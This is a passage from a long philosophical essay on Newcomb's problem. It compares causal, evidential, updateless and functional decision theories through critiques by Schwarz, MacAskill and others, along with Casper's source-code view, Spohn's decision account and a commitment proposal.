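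Nothing in the program runs backwards, since the choice comes after the lines that fill the box and no later line affects an earlier one. If someone replaced the second call to S with "both boxes", the opaque box would still hold whatever it held before. A CDT agent imagines an edit of this kind, and the edited program always pays $1,000 more with "both boxes" there than with "one box". Dai's agent instead considers what S returns in both places, with the program unedited.

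Dai also allowed the predictor to run a different subroutine, whose output either always matches that of S or is only partly correlated with it. The agent then has to reason about mathematics that it may not be able to work out in full. Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the probabilities, and he called handling this uncertainty an open problem. If this subroutine assigns a 99% probability to the forecast matching S's output, the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

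Dai's example, known as Counterfactual Mugging, shows how much his agent's viewpoint differs from that of someone inside the world. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Suppose you start with $100 and the coin lands heads. Paying now gets you nothing. But if the predictor is perfect, a program whose S pays on heads ends with $0 or $10,100, for an average of $5,050, while one whose S refuses ends with $100 either way. Dai's agent pays because it rates outputs by how the program does across all its runs, including runs that its own observations have ruled out, which is why the theory came to be called "updateless". In the ordinary Newcomb's problem the player can't see into the opaque box, so this feature makes no difference there.

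### The graph for functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reworked these ideas into a theory that resembles CDT as closely as possible. They think of the agent's decision process as carrying out a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and outputs an action. The agent asks what would happen if this same process reached another conclusion, rather than what would happen if it used another process.

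Yudkowsky and Soares compare the connection with the predictor to that between two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, though neither affects the other. Their agreement doesn't require that the people who built them learned the same arithmetic, since calculators built at opposite ends of the universe by species that discovered arithmetic independently would also agree. Yudkowsky and Soares say that systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colors have no such dependence, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

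Their graph for Newcomb's problem gives the function's output a node of its own:

```
                         +---->  act  ----------------------------+
   output of the         |                                        |
   decision function  ---|                                        +--->  money
                         |                                        |
                         +---->  prediction  ---->  opaque box  --+
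                                     ^
                                     |
                             accuracy (99%)
```

FDT intervenes on the node at the left. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Set the function's output to "one box". The act becomes one-boxing. The prediction becomes "one box" with probability 0.99, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99.
2. Work out the average: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000.
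3. Set the output to "both boxes" instead. The act becomes two-boxing, and the box is full with probability 0.01.
4. Work out the average: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

CDT intervenes on the act instead, so the probabilities of the prediction and the box's contents don't change. A player who follows CDT, and knows that the predictor has noticed this, should assign a probability of about 0.01 to the box being full. One-boxing then has an expected value of $10,000, and two-boxing $11,000.

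In FDT's causal graph, no arrow runs from the act to the prediction. If a spasm made a one-boxer take both boxes, the prediction would have been the same. Yudkowsky and Soares insist on this, and have Fiona, their imaginary follower of FDT, say that "information cannot travel backwards in time". The arrow to the prediction starts from the function's output, which isn't an event at the time of the choice. So even if one calls this arrow causal, it doesn't lead from a later event to an earlier one.

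A two-boxer may still feel that the choice has affected the past. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that because you are free to choose, you control your algorithm, and therefore also any other copy of it. On that view, a player deliberating at five has some control over a forecast made at noon, without sending a signal. On Lewis's account of causation this would be backwards causation, so defenders of FDT have to reject that account, as Horgan did.

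Fiona can work out that she will one-box, so she is nearly certain that the opaque box is full. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she still doesn't take the extra $1,000 because, when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her function returning "both boxes". Her confidence about the actual box doesn't carry over to that imagined world, where the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty.

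### When to draw the arrow to the prediction

FDT and EDT differ in which correlations they count, although on these figures FDT looks like EDT with a more elaborate diagram. In the medical cases, the diagram has an arrow from the function's output to the act but none to the disease, so FDT permits chewing gum. EDT can reach the same verdict with the tickle defense, but that defense doesn't help in another case, XOR Blackmail.

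You hear a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts how you would respond to a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either there are no termites and you will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and you won't pay. The letter arrives and explains all this. Paying would now be good news, since it would mean that you have no termites, so an EDT agent pays. Levinstein and Soares observe that the agent's function affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. An FDT agent therefore refuses, because a policy of paying costs $1,000 and does nothing to prevent termites.

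This gives one-boxers the rule that Drescher lacked, but applying it takes information that descriptions of Newcomb's problem don't always include. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed follower of FDT should then take both boxes, because changing the function's output wouldn't change the forecast. So the predictor's long record of success doesn't settle whether to draw the arrow. Yet they also write that a reliable predictor's choice depends on your algorithm however the predictor works, even if it only looks up your movements in an accurate appointment book.

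The two remarks are consistent only if "reliable" means that the forecast would have been different if you had reasoned differently. In Neal's version of the problem, the predictor may measure almost anything in the examination room. If it used a trait such as eye color because that happened to predict choices better, FDT would recommend taking both boxes, however good the predictor's record, while EDT would still recommend taking one.

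### An argument for letting the prediction vary

Levinstein and Soares adapt a case from Ahmed that might break the stalemate between Horgan and the two-boxers. Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already decided whether to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, based on a perfect prediction of where you will be. You survive only if you are in the other city. Your life is worth $1,000 to you, and traveling is free. A stranger offers to sell you, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If you let the coin decide where you go, you have an even chance of surviving. Otherwise you will certainly die.

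Let q be your probability that Death is waiting in Damascus. CDT holds his location fixed, so going to Aleppo is worth 1,000 × q dollars and staying in Damascus is worth 1,000 × (1 − q) dollars. One of these is always at least $500, while buying the coin is worth $499, which is $500 minus its $1 price. So under CDT, you should not buy the coin.

This seems to be a serious problem for CDT. The agent knows it will die without the coin, yet it won't pay a dollar for an even chance of living, because it compares its options in imagined situations where the perfect predictor is wrong. But the case doesn't favor FDT over EDT, since an EDT agent also buys the coin, as Levinstein and Soares concede. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that most causal decision theorists wouldn't agree that CDT gets such cases wrong.

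### Supposing that a fixed function returned something else

A function has only one output for a given input. If Fiona's function returns "one box", the supposition that it returns "both boxes" is false in the same way as 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Lewis's small miracle breaks a law of nature but is logically possible, whereas this supposition is true in no possible world, so there is no nearest world in which to evaluate it. Yet an agent using FDT must work out what the opaque box would contain on that supposition in order to compare two-boxing with one-boxing.

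Schwarz had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections afterwards. He begins with how mathematicians reason from false suppositions. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. In such reasoning, everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Supposing falsely that Fiona's function returns "both boxes" would therefore imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. An agent that reasoned this way couldn't rank its options.

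One could forbid the unwanted deductions, but Schwarz thinks Fiona's degrees of belief would then violate the laws of probability. While supposing that her function returns "both boxes", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Under those laws, someone who is certain of some premises must be certain of whatever follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem of James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from more basic conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability.

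He also asks how much else we should change when we suppose that FDT returns a different output. Suppose FDT in fact returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If we imagine it returning A in the first, does it still return B′ in the second? If not, FDT may sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that one event at one time had gone differently, but a function's output has no time or place.

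Yudkowsky and Soares grant that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The comparison helps somewhat for an agent that is still deliberating and doesn't yet know what its function returns. It helps less for Fiona, who can already tell that she will one-box. She is like a mathematician who has proved the conjecture and so wouldn't go on asking what the world would be like if it were false.

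They work around this by supplying the graph as an input. Instead of deducing consequences from the false supposition, the agent changes the value of one node and follows the arrows, as in the calculation above, so it never reaches absurd consequences such as a round square. But whoever draws the graph must already know that changing the function's output would change the prediction and leave the rest of arithmetic alone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares add that the theory needs a measure of similarity between algorithms, because most predictors would run only an approximation of the player. In an earlier report, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein discussed two partial attempts to formalize the updateless theory and found neither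 fully satisfactory.

Schwarz suggests a simpler repair, in which the agent supposes "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Such agents are possible, so the supposition doesn't contradict logic. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected something similar, in which the agent imagines using a different function. They say that the predictor has studied the actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine predictors of that function forecasting as if it behaved differently.

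Their reply works if the imagined replacement happens at five o'clock, but not if the player was already a different kind of agent at noon, because the predictor would then have examined that agent and forecast its choice by ordinary means. Schwarz's supposition therefore supports one-boxing coherently, but it requires the player to be different before the forecast. That would take a different past or an early miracle, as in the disputes between Lewis and his critics.

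### Schwarz on control and on winning

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the complaint that Fiona acts as though she controlled mathematics and past events. They answer that a deterministic agent following CDT faces the same problem, since it imagines several acts and picks the best even though only one is physically possible. They conclude that anyone who objects to controlling a function's output should also object to controlling an act. They also argue that the hypotheticals CDT uses are themselves impossible, because they change the act while leaving the decision function as it was.

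Schwarz denies the accusation. He says that when a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if you took one box, the imagined situation can be one where your decision process also arrives at one-boxing and the predictor has made a mistake. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that CDT and FDT are in the same position. The act imagined in CDT conflicts with the actual past or the laws of nature, while the output imagined in FDT also conflicts with logic.

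He also thinks the paper conflates what would happen if you took one box with what would happen if FDT recommended taking one. Suppose both boxes are transparent, the larger one is empty, and the predictor has been wrong before. On the ordinary reading of the English, if you took only the larger box, you would get an empty box. FDT has to rely on the second question instead, and Schwarz recommends that its defenders drop their claims about acts. They have to do so in a blackmail case, because FDT favors refusing to pay on the grounds that an agent that refuses is rarely blackmailed, which means it evaluates the refusal by situations in which there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane for someone who is already facing ruin and could escape it for a dollar, though he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

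Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the fact that followers of FDT usually end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom one compares. Among people who see a million dollars in a transparent box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. Followers of FDT get more on average because they see the million more often. Schwarz also offers a case in which followers of FDT seem to do worse. A man who follows FDT is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So he has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT in his position has none.

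Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand, and they concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely. A two-boxer will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box. The fact that FDT agents win more money is therefore weak evidence for FDT unless one already accepts its view of what depends on what.

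### Choosing a policy without changing logic

Much of this trouble comes from treating the predictor like a second copy of the player. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that Newcomb's problem doesn't require it. They give each variable in an ordinary causal graph a companion that represents the mechanism governing it. The companion of the choice is the player's decision rule, or policy, and the predictor's way of forecasting depends on that rule:

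```
   decision rule  ----+---->  choice  -------------------------------+
                      |                                              +--->  money
                      +---->  forecasting mechanism --> prediction --+
```

Intervening on the decision rule changes both the choice and the prediction, so it favors one-boxing. This is an ordinary physical intervention, and it doesn't require supposing that a function returns something other than what it actually returns. One could measure its effects by randomly assigning decision rules to players and recording their winnings. MacDermott and colleagues call this approach updateless CDT, because the agent picks a whole rule without first taking its observations into account.

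They also apply it to transparent boxes, where a player can falsify any simple forecast of the choice by doing the opposite. The graph for such a forecast contains a loop, because the choice and the prediction determine each other. They remove the loop by making the prediction depend on the decision rule instead of the decision. The predictor now fills the box if the player's rule is to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a player who follows that rule, and takes the $1,000 when there is no million, gets $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for always taking both boxes.

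The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what choosing a policy leaves out. You and a twin with identical source code sit in separate rooms, and each of you must cooperate or defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, you get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. MacDermott and colleagues picture the source code as compiling into a policy in each room. An intervention on your policy could mean either of two things:

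- It changes the physical result of compiling the code in your room. Your twin's policy stays the same, and defecting gains you $1,000 whatever the twin does.
- It changes how that code compiles everywhere. Your twin's policy changes with yours, and cooperating gets you $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

Updateless CDT uses the physical intervention and defects. FDT uses the logical one and cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues' verdicts on the main theories are as follows:

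| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

So an agent can one-box without believing that logic connects it to the predictor, but choosing a policy isn't enough for it to cooperate with its twin. The physical intervention must also come before the examination.

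Soares and Fallenstein had found this deadline in agents that can rewrite their own code. In their example, a researcher steals an agent's original code and then considers releasing a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release it only if the code shows that the agent would pay. After the theft, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. An agent that follows CDT sees no point in doing so, because the researcher is reasoning about the stolen copy, which the rewrite would not affect. Rewriting protects the agent only against predictors who read its code afterwards.

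A logical intervention affects the stolen copy's output no matter when the agent decides, because the copy and the agent compute the same function. But no experiment could reveal the intervention's effects, because nobody can assign outputs to a function at random. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem" because its followers have no known way, even in principle, to find out what they need to know. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only the observed correlation between decision rules and results, and it disagrees with FDT only in cases that philosophers already consider ill-defined. Updateless EDT requires neither a signal to the past nor false arithmetic. But it recommends one-boxing because one-boxing rules are correlated with full boxes, and two-boxers have never accepted that kind of reason.

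## The 2020 proposal that the real choice is which source code to run

In January 2020 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, proposed that decision theory is really about which source code an agent should be running when it meets the predictor. Someone has to choose that code earlier, because by the time the player starts deliberating, it is too late for the player to change it. On that reading, functional decision theory is causal decision theory applied to code instead of acts, and it needs no influence on the past.

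### Casper's argument

Casper argues that if a predictor can forecast someone's choice almost every time, what feels to that person like a free choice between boxes is their source code running. He agrees with two-boxers that a follower of CDT who has already reached the boxes can do no better than take both, though one is probably empty. He says such people are in a bad situation but don't choose badly in it, and that their mistake was being causal decision theorists in the first place.

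The source code takes the place of the earlier state in the common-cause diagram, so whoever picks the code affects both the prediction and the act by forward causation. Casper says that using CDT to select the code that will enter the game results in FDT, and he wishes FDT's inventors had called it "meta-causal". He also dislikes their term "subjunctive dependence", since he sees only an ordinary correlation due to a common factor.

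Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write in the same way. Their Fiona refuses to pay a blackmailer, even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer predicted her wrongly, because it is advantageous to be "the kind" of agent that refuses. But their theory puts the imagined change in a different place. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which covers FDT and its relatives, draws Newcomb's problem as a chain. The player's mind at 7 a.m. leads to the output of the decision algorithm, and that output leads both to the prediction and to the choice at 8 a.m. One can imagine a difference at any of three points on the chain:

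| Point of change | Who uses it | What happens to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The choice at 8 a.m. | CDT | It stays the same |
| The algorithm's output | FDT and its relatives | It changes, though the mind at 7 a.m. stays the same |
| The mind at 7 a.m. or earlier | Casper's designer | It changes through ordinary causes |

A defender of FDT can decline Casper's help. On their view, an agent's code is fixed, and the agent chooses only what that code returns, which lets it control some past events without changing or physically causing them. Like Casper, MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a version of CDT that chooses decision rules, but they add that it replaces physical causation with logical causation. By leaving this out, Casper avoids having to suppose that a fixed function returns something other than what it does, but he needs a designer who can act in time.

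Few people get to design themselves, but Casper suggests that they can do something similar by adopting new habits or ways of thinking. That seems right for anyone who forms the habit before the predictor examines them.

### When the designer has to act

Suppose a designer who follows CDT builds a robot to play Newcomb's problem at five o'clock and will keep whatever it wins. The predictor is right 99% of the time. If the designer writes the code at eleven and the predictor examines it at noon, the choice of code affects the forecast. One-boxing code wins $990,000 on average and two-boxing code wins $11,000, as in FDT's calculation. The designer therefore installs one-boxing code.

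Now suppose that the predictor examines the designer at noon, predicts which kind of robot the designer will build, and fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. The designer writes the code at one o'clock. Whatever the box holds, two-boxing code now earns $1,000 more, so CDT recommends installing it. This is Newcomb's problem again, with the designer as the player and installing the code as the act. Moving the choice to the source code therefore doesn't avoid the problem if the predictor predicts that choice too.

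A single formula covers both cases. Let d be the difference that the designer's choice of code makes to the probability of a full box. Then

advantage of one-boxing code = d × 1,000,000 − 1,000

If the predictor makes its examination after the code is written, d is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and one-boxing code has an advantage of $979,000. If the examination comes first, d is 0 and one-boxing code does $1,000 worse. The two kinds of code are equally good when d is 0.001. So a designer who isn't sure what the predictor will examine should install one-boxing code if the chance that it will examine the finished robot is more than about one in a thousand.

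The designer can do better still by making the robot's choice depend on the date of the examination. Decision theorists use the name "Son-of-CDT" for the agent that a CDT agent would write, or would turn itself into if it could edit its own code. In Newcomb's problem it would contain something like this:

```
def S(time_of_examination):
    if time_of_examination > time_this_code_was_written:
        return "one box"
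    else:
        return "both boxes"
```

Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that the moment when such an agent is written has "magical significance" for it. The agent acts as if it controlled things logically correlated with its choices, but only those causally downstream of its creation. Any further agents it builds treat that same moment as special. The date follows from CDT, though it looks arbitrary from outside. An agent rewriting itself at seven in the evening can see that the rewrite won't affect a predictor who read its code at six, so it keeps two-boxing for that predictor and expects an extra $1,000. Even if it realizes that the predictor foresaw the rewrite, its calculation doesn't change, because the rewrite didn't cause the foresight.

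Son-of-CDT is the best successor by CDT's standards only if nobody rewards or punishes agents for their code itself, apart from what the code does. Even then, it remains vulnerable to anyone who knew its author well enough. Soares and Fallenstein made this point with their example of stolen source code, and they say that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons. They wanted a theory that would let an agent reason that another instance of itself would consider the same rewrite and reach the same conclusion, which is the kind of logical connection Casper hoped to explain away.

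The designer must therefore come before everything the predictor relies on. If the predictor has studied the designer, someone would have had to choose the designer's decision procedure even earlier. In Neal's version of the problem, the predictor may know the player's history, including grades in past courses, so a player who adopts one-boxing on the morning of the examination may be years too late. If the predictor calculated the choice from the state of the world before the player was born, no moment in the player's life would be early enough. MacDermott and colleagues describe a related requirement for measuring the effects of acts by experiment. Whoever assigns the acts must be "an outsider to the system", or the predictor could foresee the assignment. If the predictor can use anything in the world's history, the outsider would have to be outside that history.

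### Spohn's earlier decision

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, had already tried to place the choice at a moment in the player's own life. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should one-box because the decision and the act are different events, and the decision can come before the prediction.

Spohn thinks the point is clearer in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money doesn't depend on whether you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, since the scan will already be over. Knowing this, you seem unable to form the intention sincerely. Spohn answers that the scientist asked you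 to decide before midnight, and that really deciding includes refusing to reconsider. A decision made in time causes both the scanner's reading and, the next day, the drinking. Its effects are good on the whole, so CDT recommends it.

Spohn draws Newcomb's problem the same way. The decision to one-box causes the prediction and, later, the act. Ordinary decision diagrams omit the decision and show only the act. Removing the decision from Spohn's diagram while keeping the information it carried leaves an arrow from the act back to the earlier prediction. He calls this a "shadow arrow", left by the hidden common cause, and denies that it represents backwards causation.

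Spohn needs the common cause to be the decision itself. Ellery Eells suggested in 1982 that an unknown factor influenced both the prediction and the player's decision. In that case the tickle defense would apply, and a player who knew their own beliefs and desires should take both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with a variant of the medical cases in which the desire to smoke, rather than a gene, causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Keeping the desire is then irrational, and a rational person ends up with neither the desire nor the habit.

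Spohn's argument fits the toxin puzzle better than Newcomb's problem. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but Newcomb's predictor doesn't, so players may never have thought about the boxes until they stand in front of them. Spohn replies that they may have been "committed to one-box all along" and discover this by deliberating, much as people can believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. He admits this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

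Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. In his version of the problem, players may have thought about it beforehand but are free to change their minds after the predictor has filled the boxes. Spohn's own account of deciding strengthens the objection. He says that, from the agent's point of view, someone who expects to decide the same matter again hasn't yet decided it. Neal's player knows that a long period of deliberation is coming, so by Spohn's standard the player hasn't decided at noon. If the player had ruled out reconsidering, Spohn's diagram would be right, but the player would have nothing left to decide in the deliberation room. As advice to someone who is still undecided at five, Spohn's argument has the same limitation as Casper's.

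### The best code and the rational act

Two-boxers can accept everything so far. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that people who can bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But binding turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. It doesn't follow from the automaton being a good idea that one-boxing would be a good decision for someone who was still deciding.

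The best code and the best act can differ, as a small game shows. You choose a color and then a number from 1 to 4, and the number is your prize in dollars. Red adds nothing to the prize, while blue adds $5 but forces your number to be 1. The best number is 4, but the best color is blue, because blue pays $6 and red pays at most $4. This doesn't make 1 a better number than 4. In the same way, a two-boxer can hold that the best code is one-boxing code and that two-boxing is the best act, and regret that one can't have both.

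One-boxers reply that nobody can submit one program to the predictor and then run another. They say a person's decision comes from whatever program that person has, so it makes no sense to praise the program and condemn its output. The decision does come from the program, and two-boxers don't dispute that. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the program affects the predictor and the act does not.

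Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about dispositions. David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a beneficial disposition, and Derek Parfit argued against him. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* sides with Parfit and describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone above a minimal level of rationality. People would benefit from being irrational, but this wouldn't make their resulting acts rational. A defender of FDT can say that the demon's victims suffer for how they think and not for what they choose. The example still shows that the benefit of having a disposition can't by itself make an act rational.

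One-boxers also ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Two-boxers usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis adds that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, since it wasn't there when they chose. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe likewise complains that it isn't fair to compare her winnings with those of a one-boxer who had more money in front of her.

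Lewis concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept his moral, that a good enough predictor can always arrange for irrational people to end up richer. His argument involves a predictor who tries to disadvantage followers of EDT, as Newcomb's predictor disadvantages followers of CDT, by leaving a million only for people expected to make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT.

- If that choice is one-boxing, then people who one-box can expect to find the million and people who two-box can't. But then EDT recommends one-boxing.
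- If it is two-boxing, the same reasoning makes EDT recommend two-boxing.
- If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves a million. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000, so EDT isn't indifferent.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor could exist. EDT always favors the act that its followers expect to be rewarded, and they never have to admit that rational people can expect to end up poorer this way. Lewis called the result a standoff.

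The case of Casper's designer partly supports both sides. The designer has a choice about the million, which Lewis's player lacks, and should care about average winnings, which the one-boxer cites in the taunt. Yudkowsky and Soares try to apply the designer's standard to the player. They say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were a different one. The philosopher Will MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that whether this is good news depends on what the parent knows. If the predictor died long ago and the parent can see into boxes that are closed to the daughter, the parent should hope that she follows CDT and takes everything. If the parent can't see inside, hearing that she one-boxes is better news, but only as evidence of what the boxes contain.

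MacAskill explains the confusion by distinguishing a standard of success from a procedure for achieving it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly recommending a procedure for agents to follow. He would apply CDT to everything separately, so the right sort of person to be might be someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though the right act in a given dilemma is to defect. With this "global" CDT, he can accept Casper's point about code without drawing a conclusion from it about acts.

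### The bomb

MacAskill devised a case in which the best code leads to an act that almost nobody would call rational. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note confirming that she had predicted Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again.

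CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would also have returned "Left", there would be no bomb, and you would save $100. MacAskill objects that this recommendation breaks his Guaranteed Payoffs principle, which requires an agent who is certain of the outcome of every option to choose the best one. He adds that a principle about near-certainty would serve as well.

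Casper accepts the case and compares the options as the code's designer would. Code that takes Right always costs $100, while code that takes Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs, which happens one time in a trillion trillion and burns the agent to death. Left-taking code is therefore better for anyone who values their life at less than 100 trillion trillion dollars. He assumes that somebody wrote the code long ago, that the predictor simulated it faithfully, and that nobody has altered it since. Without these assumptions, he says, it isn't clear what the predictor's tiny error rate refers to.

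Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, defends the verdict on similar grounds. He says that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of predictably putting agents into it. MacAskill's description implies that you might have found Left empty, so Demski would judge your policy by its average result over everything that might have happened. Another reader noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulation shows an empty Left box, then someone who would take Left there, but finds a bomb in reality, must be in the rare case where the prediction was wrong. Under updateless theories, this person should then take Right, as everyone else says. The theories imply that you should take Left and die only if the simulated person also sees a bomb.

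These replies show that Left-taking code is good code. MacAskill needn't deny this, because he asked what a person looking at the bomb should do. Casper says that success in such games requires code that commits you to "the suboptimal decision" in the rare case where the predictor has made a mistake. If the decision is suboptimal, good code doesn't make it rational, and the two-boxer's distinction still holds. Timing also matters, because a designer who wrote the code after the predictor's death, too late to affect what the predictor simulated, would install code that takes Right.

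### Predictors who never look at the code

MacAskill also doubts that FDT recommends one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because he thinks most ways of predicting people resemble the case of eye color. For example, the predictor might look only at your nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is your favorite color and you'll struggle to leave the box behind. Demski suggested accepting that FDT recommends two-boxing against such predictors. MacAskill thinks FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

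MacAskill raises two further difficulties. The first starts with a case in which some physical condition makes people one-box and also puts money in their box, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. The case is then changed so that a simple agent reads the condition and puts the money in, then a slightly cleverer agent, and so on up to a full predictor. At some point FDT must switch to one-boxing because of a tiny change in how sophisticated that agent is. Second, there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours doesn't and omits it wherever ours prints one. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite there.

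Casper addresses the problem of nationality by redefining dependence. He proposes that a predictor depends on an agent to the extent that the predictions rest on correlations that a designer couldn't spoil by choosing different code for the agent. Changing a Scot's code doesn't change the Scot's nationality, so it would spoil the correlation between nationality and choice. By contrast, a predictor who has watched the agent play many earlier games has never seen the code, but different code would have produced a different record of play. Casper thinks that the original definition wrongly excludes this predictor, but a defender of FDT can answer that the record already depends on the agent's decision procedure, though less directly.

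His definition handles MacAskill's two difficulties better than FDT's does. It uses d, which measures how much the forecast would change if the designer installed different code, so no one has to decide whether the predictor and the player run the same algorithm. If the predictor uses nationality, d is 0, and the designer installs two-boxing code. If the predictor reads the code accurately, d is close to 1. In the series of increasingly clever agents, the recommendation still switches when d passes 0.001, but near that point the two kinds of code are worth almost the same.

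But d is undefined until we specify when the designer acts. If the designer chose the code ten years ago, the record of earlier games reflects that choice. If the designer replaces the code this morning, the record comes from the old code, so d is 0, even though the predictor and her method are the same. A player therefore can't work out d in their own case by studying the predictor alone.

### Recasting the choice as a commitment

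Another proposal, from July 2026, drops the claim that one-boxing, or taking the box with the bomb, is the rational act. It treats FDT and similar theories as theories of commitment. Since everyone agrees that binding one's future self can be useful, the proposal is to do this once for all such cases, by committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People already do something like this on a small scale when they resolve to get up early and then get up despite not wanting to.

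Someone who has made this commitment and faces the bomb may think it irrational to take Left, but take it anyway out of loyalty to their past self. In the proposal's illustration, such a person weeps and reaches for the other box, but finds that they can't betray the commitment. Whether people could keep to it with their lives at stake is an empirical question. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how to make one's future self act irrationally when that is beneficial. The proposal's author doesn't think this is the whole truth, and expects a full defense of such choices to need some metaphysics after all.

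The proposal does not require backwards causation, and it accepts the two-boxer's distinction between good dispositions and rational acts. But its claim that the commitment is good by definition is too quick. A commitment made today can affect only predictions that have not yet been made. Extending it to earlier predictions adds cases in which, according to CDT, keeping the commitment brings a loss and no benefit. Son-of-CDT would exclude those cases. The proposal's reply is that hardly anyone has this problem, because nobody has been predicting people closely enough to know whether they would make such a commitment. That is plausible for everyday life. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor examined the player at noon, and a player who first thinks of making the commitment at five is committing to give up $1,000 for a forecast that the commitment did not cause.

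## The 2021 account in which imagined alternatives have different pasts

A player who is still undecided at five o'clock can no longer change what the predictor found at noon, but can imagine having been a different sort of person at noon. In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, Chris Leong (2021) argues that one-boxing requires only this. On his account, nobody has to pick the player's source code, either earlier in the player's life or from outside the universe (an idea Leong has doubts about). The player compares complete histories, each with its own past, and performs the act that belongs to the best one.

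### One real history and several constructed ones

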